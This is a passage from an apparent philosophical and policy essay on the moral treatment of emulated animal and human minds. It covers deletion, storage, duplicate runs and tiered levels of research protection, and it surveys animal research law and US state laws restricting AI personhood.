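The discount for weak connections does not apply to pain that an animal feels now. McMahan therefore thinks suffering now can be worse for an animal than dying now, even if a good life would have followed the suffering. This supports deleting an emulated mouse that is in severe pain nobody can relieve.

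Elizabeth Harman objects with the case of Tommy, a sick horse. Without surgery, Tommy will be comfortable for five years, then suffer horribly for several months and die. With surgery, he will suffer less severely for two weeks and then live healthily for another fifteen years. Vets should obviously operate, but Harman thinks McMahan's account implies that they shouldn't, because Tommy is only weakly connected to the horse who will suffer in five years. McMahan replies that an individual's future interests also count, and in five years Tommy will have a very strong interest in not suffering. The reply works, and it means that keepers should count a simulated mouse's future pain in full as long as the mouse is going to keep running.

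He is less comfortable with the case of an animal that, if saved, would have a few happy days, five neutral years and then several weeks of intense suffering. The account can imply that people should save it, which he admits is counterintuitive. In his example nobody can prevent the later suffering, but the keepers of an emulated mouse could normally do so by stopping the program before the bad weeks began.

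None of these accounts fully explains why it is wrong to kill a person. McMahan gives the example of someone who has one day left and will spend it lying in bed. He loses very little by dying today, but killing him is still seriously wrong because it fails to respect him as an autonomous person. The same is true of deleting an emulated woman the day before she was going to end her run anyway, but not of deleting an emulated mouse, which isn't an autonomous person.

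### Whether mice are replaceable

Peter Singer has argued that some animals are replaceable. Suppose a farmer has a hen that enjoys its life but has no thoughts about its future. He kills it painlessly and raises another hen, which would not otherwise have existed and which lives just as well. The world contains as much happiness as before, and the killing has frustrated nobody's plans, so Singer thinks it need not be wrong. He doesn't say the same of people, because killing a person frustrates their plans, and creating someone else doesn't make up for that.

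Emulated mice fit this argument better than hens do, because a laboratory could delete one mouse and start another, fully grown, in the same second, while a farmer has to wait for a chick to grow up. Shulman and Bostrom warn that economic pressure could lead companies to replace digital minds very often, deleting old versions to free the hardware for more productive ones. Such frequent replacement could create enormous numbers of short lives.

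Tom Regan objected that Singer treats animals like interchangeable cups, with only their contents mattering. The first mouse doesn't benefit from the second mouse's happiness. McMahan (2008), in *Eating animals the nice way*, disputes the common claim that farmed animals are better off for having existed, because "better" compares two conditions an animal could be in, and an animal that never exists isn't in any condition. So deleting the first mouse makes it worse off than it would have been, but starting the second doesn't make anyone better off.

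A defender of Singer can answer that a life may be good for the one who lives it without being better than the alternative. McMahan accepts this and thinks there is some reason to create good lives. He also thinks the reason to benefit someone who already exists is sometimes stronger. If he is right, a replacement makes up for part of the loss, and how much is a matter of judgment.

Singer's argument may also fail to show that people aren't replaceable. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked why a person wouldn't be replaceable too, if what matters is how many preferences are satisfied and a new person could have just as many satisfied. Singer suggested treating each unsatisfied preference as a debt, so that satisfying a new person's preferences only cancels debts created along with that person. But then creating almost anyone is a loss, because hardly anyone gets everything they want.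 Human infants are also a problem for his argument, since they have no plans for the future either. Singer largely accepts this and says that killing a healthy infant is wrong mainly because of its effect on the parents. Many people take this as a reason to reject his argument.

Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only when the replacement exists and has at least as good a life. A laboratory can't use it to justify deleting a contented mouse and leaving the computer idle, or replacing the mouse with another for a pain study.

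### Indefinite storage

A keeper who doesn't want to run a simulated mouse or delete it can save its state and switch it off. The mouse feels nothing in storage. The only advantage of storage over deletion is that someone might restart the mouse. If nobody ever does, it loses exactly what it would have lost through deletion.

That chance isn't always worth having. Let $r$ be the probability that somebody restarts the mouse and $p$ the probability that it then has a good life. If a good life would be worth $G$ to it and a bad one would cost it $H$, storage is worth

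$$r\,[\,pG-(1-p)H\,]$$

more than deletion. Suppose there is a 70% chance that whoever restarts the mouse will treat it well, but a bad life would be three times as bad as a good one would be good. The bracket is then $0.7-0.9=-0.2$ in units of $G$, so deletion is better for the mouse however unlikely a restart is. A laboratory should therefore store a mouse only if it has some control over who can run it.

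Bostrom and Shulman recommend keeping the final states of the most advanced current AI systems in permanent storage, so that people can revive them later and give them better lives. They think spending about 0.1% of a system's running cost on this might be reasonable. Where saving the final state is too expensive, they suggest saving enough to recompute it exactly, such as the starting state, the random numbers and the inputs. This would be a bad way to store a simulated mouse after a painful experiment, because recomputing its final state would mean running the experiment again and repeating the pain.

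Unlike a mouse, an emulated woman can expect to wake from a pause. She might agree to be switched off for a weekend while engineers replace some hardware. If they leave her off for forty years, she feels nothing in that time, but her daughter grows old and her novel goes out of date. The patient in the cold operating theatre agreed to an hour, and surgeons who left him there for decades would have wronged him even if he woke up in perfect health. If the engineers never restart the woman, she will never learn that they broke their word. Most people think it is wrong to break a promise to a dying person for the same reason it is wrong to break one to anybody else, though some think that people can't be wronged by what they never experience.

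BioEdge asks whether emulations could demand a right to be run from time to time. If an emulated woman agreed to be paused, a restart date and an outsider with the power to enforce it would be more useful to her than such a general right.

Storage may be most valuable for badly damaged human emulations. Live Science reports that it is uncertain whether researchers could store them while trying to make a better version, but storage ends any suffering, uses few resources and leaves open the possibility of repair. But the emulations can't consent, so their keepers would need to review the decision regularly and restart them if repair became possible.

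### Two copies, one experience or two

If two computers run the same simulated mouse in exactly the same way at the same time, there may be two experiences or only one. In a paper about duplicated brains, Bostrom calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification. The dispute is about how much experience there is, not whether there are two mice.

He argues for Duplication mainly from the consequences of denying it. Suppose a brain is in severe pain and someone is thinking of making an exact copy. If Unification is true, the copy would add no pain, so pain would be no reason not to make it. Torturing someone would also add no pain if an exact copy of the victim's brain were in the same state somewhere else. The universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible brain state probably occurs somewhere, and under Unification nobody could then cause any pain.

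Bostrom also argues that scientific evidence depends on counting identical experiences separately. In an infinite universe, some observers will measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation wrongly. A reading of 2.7 kelvin is still good evidence because far more observers get the right figure than any particular wrong one. If identical experiences counted as one, experiences of right and wrong readings would be about equally common, and a measurement would no longer be evidence of anything.

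To find out when a second experience would begin, he imagines slicing every wire of a computer lengthwise, insulating the halves from each other and then moving them apart to make two computers. He thinks the second stream of experience starts when the insulation goes in, because from then on each half would respond separately if its input changed. This matters to laboratories that run every calculation twice to catch errors. If the paired circuits merge their results after each elementary operation, the duplicated parts are too simple to support any experience. If the circuits run a whole painful test separately and compare results only at the end, the test happens twice.

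Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, explains why someone might still think that identical copies of a mind have only one experience between them. If a conscious experience depends only on how a system processes information, then physical facts about the system, including how many copies of it exist, shouldn't affect the experience. Kent also uses the example of splitting wires to suggest that there may be no sharp difference between running a program once and running it several times.

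Kent imagines Alice, who is 21 and terminally ill, and asks whether emulating the same good life for her $N$ times is as worthwhile as emulating $N$ different people once each. Replication futility is the view that the repeats add nothing. Replication inferiority is the weaker view that they add less than new people would. Both views are compatible with every run of Alice having its own experiences. Kent doesn't commit to a full theory, but he finds it hard to believe that a billion identical Alices would be as good as a billion different people. He sees no good reason to treat simultaneous runs differently from successive ones.

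### One test, a thousand runs

Suppose a laboratory runs a painful ten-minute test on an emulated mouse 1,000 times from the same snapshot, with the same inputs and the same random numbers. In a second version, the random numbers differ slightly between runs after the first minute, so the runs are not identical, but the mouse's experience is almost the same in each. The table shows how many minutes of pain a committee should count under each view. For replication inferiority, the second run is assumed to count half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on.

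| View | Identical runs | Slightly different runs |
|---|---|---|
| Every run is a separate experience and counts in full | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Identical runs share one experience | 10 | 9,001 |
| Repeats add nothing | 10 | A little over 10 |
| Repeats add less and less | About 75 | A little over 75 |

Ten thousand minutes is almost a week. In the second row, the thousand runs share the first minute and then separate, which gives $1+9\times1{,}000=9{,}001$ minutes. This is awkward for that view, because a change the mouse could hardly notice multiplies the pain by 900.

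Kent avoids the jump by arguing that if exact repeats have little value, near-exact ones can't have much more. Changing the shade of one pixel in someone's visual field hardly changes what her life is worth. But it is then hard to limit the discount to near-exact repeats. Kent wonders whether the lives of two worker ants, or two cows, differ enough to count separately. Laboratory mice from one inbred strain, living in identical cages, also have very similar lives, and few people would say that hurting the hundredth matters less than hurting the first.

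His examples also involve good lives, and the reasons for discounting those don't carry over well to pain. A universe full of identical Alices seems dull, but dullness doesn't make pain less bad. He also feels it would be unfair to give Alice a thousand lives and other people none. With pain, fairness is a reason to give repetition more weight, since it seems worse to hurt one mouse a thousand times than to hurt a thousand mice once.

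A committee doesn't need to be sure that every run counts. If it gives a 10% chance to the view in the first row and a 90% chance to the view that there is only one experience, the expected pain from the identical runs is

$$0.1\times10{,}000+0.9\times10=1{,}009$$

minutes, a hundred times as much as a single run. The laboratory would also have nothing to gain, because identical runs produce identical data. It could run the test once and keep the recording. Only runs that differ can teach it anything new, and those are the runs for which it is hardest to claim that the pain doesn't add up.

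### Rules for mice and for people

The same thousand runs would be much harder to justify with an emulated woman. She might volunteer, but Live Science reports that it is an open question whether an emulation may agree to a painful or even lethal experiment if a backup will replace her. Each copy started from the snapshot would feel the pain and face deletion herself. If the runs are identical, one copy's refusal means that they all refuse. Once the runs differ, researchers have to ask each copy separately, and a copy that wants to go on living needs either hardware to run on or storage with a set restart date. A laboratory shouldn't make a thousand copies unless it can provide this for all of them.

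A simulated person's consent isn't enough to justify copying her without limit. Bostrom and Shulman worry that an unusually compliant person could make so many copies of herself that they form a huge, exploited underclass. Two copies of the same person would also both have a claim to her house, marriage and contracts, a problem that doesn't arise when copying a mouse.

| Decision | Emulated mouse | Emulated woman |
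|---|---|---|
| Pausing | The keeper may decide | She agrees first, except in an emergency, and knows when she will restart |
| Copying | A committee approves the number of runs | She consents, a limit applies, and each copy has a say in its own future |
| Keeping a snapshot | Keep one if a restart is likely to give the mouse a good life | Keep one unless she objects, and let her decide who may run it |
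| Deleting | Relief from pain is enough, and so is a serious shortage of resources | Only at her own considered request |

Other rules should be the same for both. Keepers should count pain even in runs they later erase. Restarting a snapshot should require the same approval as starting a new mind. A second person should check the reasons for deleting the last copy, because it is the only step nobody can reverse.

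It would be best for the nine mice with damaged nerves if the laboratory deleted them and restarted the original mouse in a comfortable cage, from a snapshot taken before the injury. They would lose less than three weeks of experience, most of it spent in pain or under a pain block. If the laboratory also deletes that snapshot, it ends the mouse's life and should have a reason that would justify killing a healthy mouse.

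An emulated woman's request to go back to an earlier snapshot needs more care. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, the second Shriya becomes severely depressed and ends her life, hoping that a third, restored from a backup made before the depression, will have a happier life. Schwitzgebel asks whether this is suicide. If a depressed emulated woman asked to go back, her keepers could offer her treatment first. If she still wanted to go back, they could store her present state instead of deleting it. If a better treatment later became available, the woman restored from the snapshot could help decide whether to restart the stored state.

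## Setting levels of protection

An ethics committee that judges every simulated mind from scratch will eventually treat similar minds differently. Sandberg's advice to treat an emulated mouse like a living one helps with complete emulations, but most models are partial, and some future ones will be damaged or altered. A fixed set of levels of protection would make decisions more consistent, and a committee can borrow much of it from existing schemes for other hard cases.

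### Organoids, laboratory animals and doubtful cases

A brain organoid is a tiny piece of brain tissue grown from human stem cells. A complex enough organoid might feel something but would have no way to show it. In 2018, researchers in San Diego reported organoids with electrical waves like those of premature infants, though this doesn't show that they were conscious. Koplin and Savulescu (2020), in *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research*, propose three tiers of protection.

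The lowest tier is for organoids that could not plausibly be conscious, and researchers may treat these like other human tissue. The middle tier is for organoids that might be conscious. Research on these must promise benefits that outweigh the harm, use as few organoids as possible, and cause no severe long-term suffering unless the goal is critically important. The highest tier is for organoids that might develop advanced abilities, perhaps because researchers have connected them to a robotic body. Researchers must test these organoids for new abilities and meet any needs those abilities create, such as a need for company.

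The tiers grade organoids first by how likely they are to be conscious and then by their cognitive capacity. To estimate the likelihood of consciousness, Koplin and Savulescu compare the organoid with a human fetal brain. Some estimates put the start of consciousness at about 25 weeks and the start of pain at about 30, but consciousness could begin as early as 20 weeks. Koplin and Savulescu would therefore protect any organoid that resembles the brain of a 20-week fetus.

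Even in the highest tier, a large enough benefit can justify harming the organoid. Koplin and Savulescu note that absolute rights against harm usually belong only to persons, and they don't expect organoids to become persons. A complete emulation of a human adult would have a person's abilities as soon as it started running, so a scheme for simulations needs a further level of protection.

Animal research law grades procedures by the severity of the harm. Under the European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010), taking a small sample from an animal's tail is mild, withholding food from an adult rat for 48 hours is moderate, and inescapable electric shocks are severe. A fourth class, non-recovery, covers animals that never wake from the anaesthetic. The class depends on the worst effects an individual animal is likely to experience after researchers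 have taken every appropriate step to reduce them. The UK government's *Advisory notes on recording and reporting the actual severity of regulated procedures* (2014) include a class below mild. Laboratories record afterwards how bad the animal's experience was at its worst.

The earlier study of nerve pain shows how the classes work. The original plan would leave each emulated mouse in pain for two weeks. If that pain were moderate, the study would still be classed as severe, because the pain would be long-lasting. Blocking the pain for the first 13 days would leave each mouse in pain for little more than a day, and the study might drop to the moderate class.

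The classes don't work as well for copies. Pinching a mouse's tail once would probably be classed as mild. Pinching it a thousand times could be moderate or severe, because the class also depends on frequency and cumulative suffering. But pinching a thousand copies once each would still be mild, because no copy feels more than one pinch. A committee that uses the classes for simulations therefore also needs to limit the total pain across all copies.

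Birch grades the evidence with his categories of sentience candidates and investigation priorities. For candidates, he wants precautions in proportion to the risk. He suggests that a panel of ordinary citizens, informed by experts, choose the precautions by debating whether each is permissible in principle, adequate, reasonably necessary and consistent.

Suppose a proposed precaution would give an emulated mouse a virtual painkiller in every experiment. This seems permissible in principle, but it is adequate only if the model includes the circuits the painkiller acts on. It isn't reasonably necessary when the mouse is just choosing between two sugar solutions. It is consistent with giving living mice painkillers after surgery. The panel might therefore require the painkiller only in experiments that could cause the mouse pain.

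### Five levels

The table combines these schemes into five levels. The combination is new, and the last column shows which parts come from the literature.

| Level | Trigger | Protections it adds | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Any simulation of a nervous system | A record of the model's parts, its harmful inputs and the number of runs | New |
| Watch | Too little evidence of sentience so far, but further study could plausibly supply it | No harmful inputs without a scientific reason, and a review before anyone adds a missing part | Trigger from Birch, protections new |
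| Animal | A realistic possibility of sentience | A licence, a weighing of harm against benefit, the three Rs, limits on severity and total pain, care for its needs | Birch, Koplin and Savulescu and animal research law, except the limit on total pain |
| Ward | As for Animal, and the mind has some human-like capacities, has lost them, or would develop them with reasonable care | Tests for new abilities, a guardian, only slight harms unless the mind itself benefits, no deletion except to end suffering | Tests from Koplin and Savulescu, the rest adapted from rules for children |
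| Person | As for Animal, and the mind has language, plans and a sense of its own life | Consent, privacy, a right to refuse, and no deletion except at its own request | Consent from Bostrom and Shulman, the rest from earlier proposals for human emulations |

A committee needs to know both the mind's level of protection and the experiment's severity class. At the Animal level, it could approve mild and moderate experiments if the benefits outweigh the harm, and severe ones only for a critically important goal. At the Ward level, it could approve only mild experiments, unless a harsher one might help the mind itself. At the Person level, an experiment would need the mind's consent and should also stay within the limits that protect human volunteers.

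A few uses can be banned without weighing their benefits against their harms. Bostrom and Shulman say that nobody should create suffering digital minds for entertainment. They would allow a contented digital actor to play someone in pain, provided that nothing inside the actor suffers. The same ban could apply from the Watch level up, and would cover a game in which players torment a virtual fly.

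*Dimensional welfare beyond pain* argues that legal protection for possibly sentient animals must cover more than pain. The Animal level therefore includes all the needs in the Five Domains model. A simulated mouse that can't feel pain may still be hungry or frightened, and removing its pain shouldn't release its keepers from their other duties.

None of the levels depends on how conscious a mind is. Kreitmair argues in *Consciousness and the Ethics of Human Brain Organoid Research* that it is a mistake to match moral status and research protections to degrees of consciousness. A committee also could not measure those degrees in a simulation, though it can test whether a mind makes plans.

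To set a simulation's level of protection, the committee begins with the audit, then applies Sandberg's rule to a complete emulation or Birch's categories to a partial model. Next it disconnects anything that could fake language, planning or a sense of the future, such as a ready-made speech generator, and tests for these abilities. If the committee can't decide between two levels, it should choose the higher one because, as Koplin and Savulescu argue, treating an advanced mind as a simple one is a worse mistake than the reverse.

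### Six placements

| Simulation | Level | Equal consideration | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm model | Record | Same | Same |
| Eon's fly | Watch | Same | Same |
| Faithful fly | Animal | Counts its pain in full, after allowing for doubt and its welfare range | Accepts more pain for the same benefit |
| Faithful mouse | Animal | Same limits on pain as for an infant that suffers equally | Accepts more pain for the same benefit |
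| Emulated infant | Ward | Same limits on pain as for a mouse that suffers equally | Full rights if potential or species is enough |
| Emulated adult | Person | Strong protection because she has more to lose | Full rights because of her status |

A record is enough for the worm model BAAIWorm, because Birch classes even living roundworms only as investigation priorities and the model reproduces only part of what they do. A complete emulation of a worm would belong at the Watch level.

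Birch considers adult insects sentience candidates, but Eon's fly model lacks hunger, learning and neuromodulators. It belongs at the Watch level because adding these could make it a candidate. Eon would need a review before adding, for example, a nerve cord that carries injury signals to the brain. The chief executive's claim that the fly is conscious doesn't affect its level.

A complete emulation of a fly goes at the Animal level, though this is the least certain of the six placements. In the earlier worked example, its chance of feeling anything was 12% or 2%, depending on how the theories of consciousness were combined, and Birch's definition of a candidate has no numerical cut-off. Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues point out in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* that the practical results of precaution depend on what counts as an excessive risk.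 If a committee set the cut-off at 5%, the fly would be a candidate under the 12% estimate but not under the 2% estimate.

The fly is also a problem for Birch's consistency test, because researchers can kill thousands of living flies without a licence, and it would be odd to require one for hurting an emulated fly. Bostrom and Shulman would give digital minds the protections that comparable animals ought to have, which may be stronger than the protections those animals now get. On that view, the committee should keep the emulated fly at the Animal level and argue for better treatment of living flies. It could keep the burden small by approving whole types of mild experiment rather than reviewing them one by one.

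A faithfully emulated mouse is at the same level as the fly, but proportionate precautions for it are stricter because it is more likely to feel and can probably feel more. *The Interests of Digital Minds* describes the protections for laboratory mice in the United Kingdom, where the project, the laboratory and everyone who works on the project need licences, and an animal welfare body reviews the work. An emulated mouse could have the same protections, plus a limit on the number of copies.

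**The emulated infant.** An emulated infant would be at the Animal level if judged only by what it can do now, but it is a ward because it could grow up. Bostrom and Shulman summarise a different reason for protecting infants, from the philosopher Mary Anne Warren. She thinks a being's relationships with people can raise its status above what its abilities alone would give it, as they do for babies and pets. This would protect an emulated infant whom a family had adopted but might not protect one that a laboratory kept on a server, so potential is a safer basis for protection. CyberChild wouldn't qualify as a ward because nothing in it could grow up.

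A badly damaged human emulation also belongs at the Ward level. Kagan gives a severely disabled human a higher status than an animal with similar abilities, because the process that produced the human could easily have produced someone with typical abilities. This reasoning fits a failed copy of a human brain well. People who reject it can still support the Ward level because the emulation might recover.

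The worked example gave a complete emulation of a human adult only a 40% chance of feeling anything, but a right to refuse an experiment can't be granted in proportion to that chance. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue only that some possible artificial minds deserve moral consideration similar to a human's. An emulated adult who can reason, plan and form friendships is among the best candidates. Bostrom and Shulman would not allow any mind that can give informed consent to be made to work without it.

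### Where the two sides part

Defenders of equal consideration and defenders of hierarchy have no reason to disagree about the Record and Watch levels, because those levels depend on evidence of sentience. Both sides also oppose pointless pain and think that deleting the emulated woman is worse than deleting a mouse. They disagree about experiments that would hurt the mouse but help people.

Suppose an experiment would put the emulated mouse in severe pain for ten hours. With the earlier figures of 0.38 for the chance that it can feel and 0.40 for its welfare range, the expected cost is

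$$10\times0.38\times0.40=1.52$$

hours of severe human pain. If the experiment would spare patients one hour of such pain, a follower of Singer should reject it. Someone who gives a mouse a tenth of a human's status would count the cost as about nine minutes and could approve it. The two would agree to reject the experiment if it spared patients five minutes, and neither would object on these grounds if it spared them two hours.

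They divide differently over the infant. A follower of Singer who considers only total suffering can't accept a painful experiment on the mouse but refuse an equally painful one on the infant when the benefits and side effects are the same. Defenders of hierarchy can if they count potential or species, but those who count only present abilities would have to treat the infant much like the mouse. The Ward level is therefore a compromise on this point, and a committee that adopts it should admit it has taken a side.

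### Lowering a mind to escape its level

Koplin and Savulescu suggest editing an organoid's genes so that it can't suffer more than the research requires. This makes sense before the organoid is conscious, and a laboratory does something similar when it builds a simulated mouse that can't feel pain. Removing capacities from a mind that is already running is far more worrying. For example, a company could remove an emulated woman's language and plans, then claim that she now belongs at the Animal level.

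To prevent this, a mind should keep the highest level of protection it has ever had. The rule also has to cover scans, or the company could avoid it by editing a scan of a whole human brain before starting it. The resulting mind would be a ward, unless the company could show that what remained was not a sentience candidate, as with an isolated retina. The rule would also prevent a researcher with good motives from using an edited human scan as a laboratory animal to study how a brain works without its language areas.

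A complete ban on edits would be too strict, because some are good for the mind, such as one that cures chronic pain. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting earlier saved states of a mind approve or veto later changes after seeing their effects. This would catch a company that had edited away the woman's wish to complain, because her earlier saved state would still have it. But waking that earlier state creates a second woman with her own claim to go on living. The method also doesn't work for mice, since a mouse can't judge what somebody has done to its copy.

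Laboratories can also design a model to receive a low level of protection. If a committee treats learning as a sign of sentience, a designer can leave it out. Birch calls such manipulation of markers the gaming problem and advises people to discount any marker that someone may have gamed. A committee can likewise refuse to lower a model's protection for a missing marker unless the laboratory can explain the omission. This will sometimes be unfair to a laboratory that left out learning only because it didn't know how to model it.

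### Minds that outgrow their level

Koplin and Savulescu would test organoids for any advanced abilities the organoids could plausibly develop. Simulated minds need such tests too, perhaps very often, because an emulated infant running at a hundred times natural speed would reach the age of two in about a week.

Reviews should therefore be scheduled by the time that passes for the simulated mind, like a keeper's checks on a simulated mouse. At that speed, a monthly review would be due every seven hours of real time. The laboratory would have to pay for frequent checks, pause the infant until the reviewers were ready, or run it more slowly. Natural speed is probably best for the infant anyway, because living people could then raise it.

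Under Birch's run-ahead principle, rules for possibly sentient AI should anticipate credible future developments as well as the risks of current technology. The same idea can apply to a single mind. If a laboratory plans to upgrade an emulated mouse until it can talk, the mouse should become a ward before the upgrade begins. The drawback is that some upgrades will fail, leaving the laboratory with a guardian and strict limits for what is still an ordinary mouse.

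### Thresholds nobody can measure

Experts disagree on a threshold even for human fetuses. Koplin and Savulescu use 20 weeks, while Birch counts fetuses as sentience candidates from about 13 weeks, the start of the second trimester, and would change that threshold whenever the earliest credible estimate changed. Setting a threshold for simulations is harder because they have no age that researchers could compare with a fetus's.

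The usual remedy is to replace the threshold with a feature that people can check. Birch proposes that an organoid is a candidate if it has a functioning brainstem, or an artificial equivalent, that regulates arousal and produces cycles of sleep and waking. If a committee applied this rule to the simulated mouse cortex described earlier, adding a working brainstem would move the simulation from Watch to Animal. But the rule doesn't help with flies, which have no brainstem, and a laboratory could avoid it by leaving the brainstem out.

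Koplin and Savulescu also support tests that send a magnetic pulse into a brain and measure how complex the electrical response is. Researchers could run a similar test on a simulation in seconds. A simple response would suggest that the model is missing something important, but a complex one would be little evidence that the simulation feels anything, as would an accurate emulation's reports of pain.

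In a commentary on Birch's book, Lakhany argues that no such standard can be neutral. Birch accepts that reasonable people may think all living things are conscious, yet he excludes plants by requiring evidence that those people consider irrelevant. Keeping this requirement means taking a side, while dropping it would make every living thing a candidate and leave the category useless as a guide. The objection seems right, but a committee has to take a side to make any decision. It can publish its standard and review it regularly, as Birch recommends for all such decisions. Laboratories will then face the risk that a model's level of protection will change during a study.

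### Protections that stop harmless work

Rules can also protect too much. Bostrom and Shulman point out that existing learning programs, given a virtual body, could meet most of the behavioural criteria for animal pain. For example, they could guard an injured limb and seek out virtual painkillers. If behaviour alone were enough for the Animal level, researchers might need a licence for a simple game character, and processing such applications could delay approval of a spinal cord model that could spare living mice.

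Zuradzki, another of Birch's commentators, wants the justification for erring on the side of sentience to take more account of the field in question. This matters for simulations because the effects of overprotection differ between fields. A fetus may be given an unnecessary anaesthetic during surgery, but overprotecting a simulated spinal cord may lead researchers to go back to experimenting on living mice.

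Birch proposes that any ban on organoid research should target only the particular type of organoid that has become a candidate. A committee could likewise restrict complete mouse emulations while leaving models of a retina or a patch of cortex unrestricted. Bostrom and Shulman add that a careful laboratory shouldn't adopt rules so burdensome that it falls behind its rivals, and they would prefer several organisations to act together. However, painful experiments can continue while a laboratory waits for others to act.

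A narrow rule will also miss some minds. In the worked example, a fly model with identical cells had a 0.75% chance of feeling anything. If a laboratory ran a painful test on a million copies, it would expect 7,500 copies to be in pain on average. The Record level should therefore limit the number of harmful runs, and a model that exceeds the limit should move up to Watch. Any limit will be arbitrary, and a laboratory could stay below it by dividing its work among several projects.

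## Enforcing protection

An ethics committee can place an emulated mouse at the Animal level, but this protects the mouse only if somebody can make the laboratory comply. Very little existing law would help. In Britain, a researcher needs a licence to experiment on a living mouse but not to run the same experiment on an emulated one.

### Animal research law

The British rule covers living vertebrates, so it doesn't apply to an emulated mouse, which has only a simulated backbone and which few people would call alive. The European Union's directive has severity classes that would suit simulations fairly well, but it protects animals, and a court would have to interpret that word very broadly to include an emulation.

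American law gives less protection to begin with. As Chomanski points out, the Animal Welfare Act excludes farm animals, rats and mice, although laboratories use rats and mice most. He also cites legal scholars who think officials enforce the Act poorly, and one who thinks it does animals more harm than good.

The obvious amendment would extend animal protection laws to emulations of the animals they already cover. This would protect emulated mice in Britain but not in the United States, where the law doesn't cover living mice. Congress could add emulated mice separately, but it would be strange to protect them and not living mice. In either country, the amendment wouldn't cover a simulated mouse cortex, because it isn't an emulation of a whole animal.

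### Laws against personhood

A welfare law is not enough for an emulated woman, because she has to be a legal person to own property or bring a case in her own name. Davis (2025), in *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed*, defines a legal person as an entity with at least one legal right or duty. Corporations are legal persons for some purposes, and Utah treats pets like persons in one respect, so that money people leave for a pet's care is used for that purpose.

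According to Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), no court or government has recognised a robot or an AI system as a legal person, with the doubtful exception of Saudi Arabia. In 2017 the country announced that a robot called Sophia was a citizen, probably as a publicity stunt.

Some American states have passed laws to keep AI systems from becoming legal persons. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts bills in 12 states since 2022 and says four states have enacted bans. Liebman disputes one of the four, North Dakota, where legislators removed the ban and passed a general definition of "person" instead.

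| Law or bill | Wording that matters | Covers an emulated woman? | Covers an emulated mouse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2022 | No personhood for "artificial intelligence", "nonhuman animals" or "inanimate objects" | Probably | Almost certainly |
| North Dakota, 2023 | A general definition of "person" | Unclear | Unclear |
| Utah, 2024 | The same three categories as Idaho, among others | Probably | Almost certainly |
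| Tennessee, 2026 | "Person" excludes "a software program" | Yes | Yes |
| Missouri, bill | AI systems are "non-sentient entities" | If an emulation counts as AI | If an emulation counts as AI |

The earliest of these laws had little to do with AI or copied brains. The sponsor of Idaho's law was mainly worried about rivers and animals being given rights. Liebman reports that the sponsor's first draft denied personhood to "animals", which would have included people, and that she changed this to "nonhuman animals" within a week. The final text, in Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), also has a sentence protecting corporations.

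Utah's wording gives an emulated woman the most room to argue that she isn't barred from legal personhood. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) lists eleven entries, ending with any other member of "a taxonomic domain" that isn't human. That entry doesn't cover her, because a taxonomic domain is the broadest grouping of living things and a program doesn't belong to one. The entry for "artificial intelligence" might not cover her either. The full text, in AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024), defines "land" and "body of water" but not AI. Her lawyer could argue that engineers copied a natural intelligence rather than designing an artificial one.

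The state could reply that anything that thinks on a computer is AI, and that a computer is an inanimate object anyway. She could answer that she is a process running on the computer, not the computer. Even if she persuaded the judge that she is human, she might still lose, because the entries for AI and inanimate objects make no exception for humans.

The legislators' intentions would also count against the emulated woman, so a judge who looked at the purpose of the law would probably rule against her. Utah's sponsor said that his bill "identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it". *Legal Personhood of Potential People* concludes from the debates in Utah and Idaho that the sponsors wanted personhood for *Homo sapiens* only.

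Tennessee's law makes it much harder for her to claim legal personhood. According to a summary by the bill tracker FastDemocracy (2025), "person" in the state's code does not include a software program, computer hardware or any type of machine. An emulation like her is a software program by any ordinary definition. Her best argument would be that the law only defines the word for the state's statutes, so a judge could still recognise her as a person under the constitution or judge-made law.

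These laws matter less for the emulated mouse. A legislature can make it a crime to torture an animal without making the animal a person, and it could do the same for an emulation. The Nonhuman Rights Project (2025), an American group that brings cases on behalf of animals, reads Utah's law as forbidding legal rights for any entity that isn't human. Even on that reading, Utah could punish cruelty to an emulated mouse, as long as the keeper owed the duty to the public and the mouse had no right of its own.

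Bills that deny sentience are more dangerous, because they could undermine protection for both animal-like and human-like minds. Ohio's House Bill 469 would bar anyone from considering an AI system conscious or self-aware. If emulations counted as AI systems, an Ohio court would have to ignore even overwhelming evidence that an emulated mouse was in pain.

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticizes the bills and laws it examined because none has an expiry date or a way to account for new science. It suggests a ten-year limit, after which legislators would have to vote again, or an automatic review if a body such as the National Academies found that the science had changed. Either change would leave the rule in force for now, so a legislator who is sure that today's AI feels nothing has little reason to object.

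Alexander and Simon (2025), in *Ohio's AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future*, also consider the Ohio bill too broad. The bill may not pass soon. Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, chairs a committee with eight AI bills before it, and he said in November 2026 that none was ready for a vote (News 5 Cleveland, *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*).

### Licences, committees and inspectors

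A legislature that decided to protect emulations would need to keep unsuitable people from making them, monitor the people who do make them, and penalize abuse. Chomanski doubts that a central authority would do any of this well. Its staff may care more about their own interests than about the emulations, and even those who care may not know what an emulation needs.

Chomanski compares a licence to create emulations with proposals to license parents. The philosopher Christopher Freiman argues that good standards for parents may exist, but that politics would determine how officials applied them. Chomanski expects the same for emulations, especially if making them brings money or prestige, because laboratories would then try to influence whoever grants the licences. The fear is reasonable, though he admits the comparison is speculative. A licence for creators also would not cover people who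 obtain a finished emulation, so anyone who stores or runs one should need a licence too.

There is some evidence on monitoring from child protection. Chomanski cites studies that found no effect of compulsory reporting and official investigations on children's wellbeing. But agencies mostly investigate families that are already in trouble, and it is hard to know how those children would have done without an investigation.

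Inspecting a laboratory that runs emulations should also be easier than inspecting a family. A laboratory can record everything that happens to an emulated mouse, while an official can't go back and see what happened in a family's home. The main danger is unrecorded runs, which an inspector could look for by comparing the records with the computer's workload. If a machine did enough computing for 1,200 hours of mouse life and the records show 900, the laboratory has to explain the other 300. Chomanski mentions energy use as a possible way to find secret laboratories.

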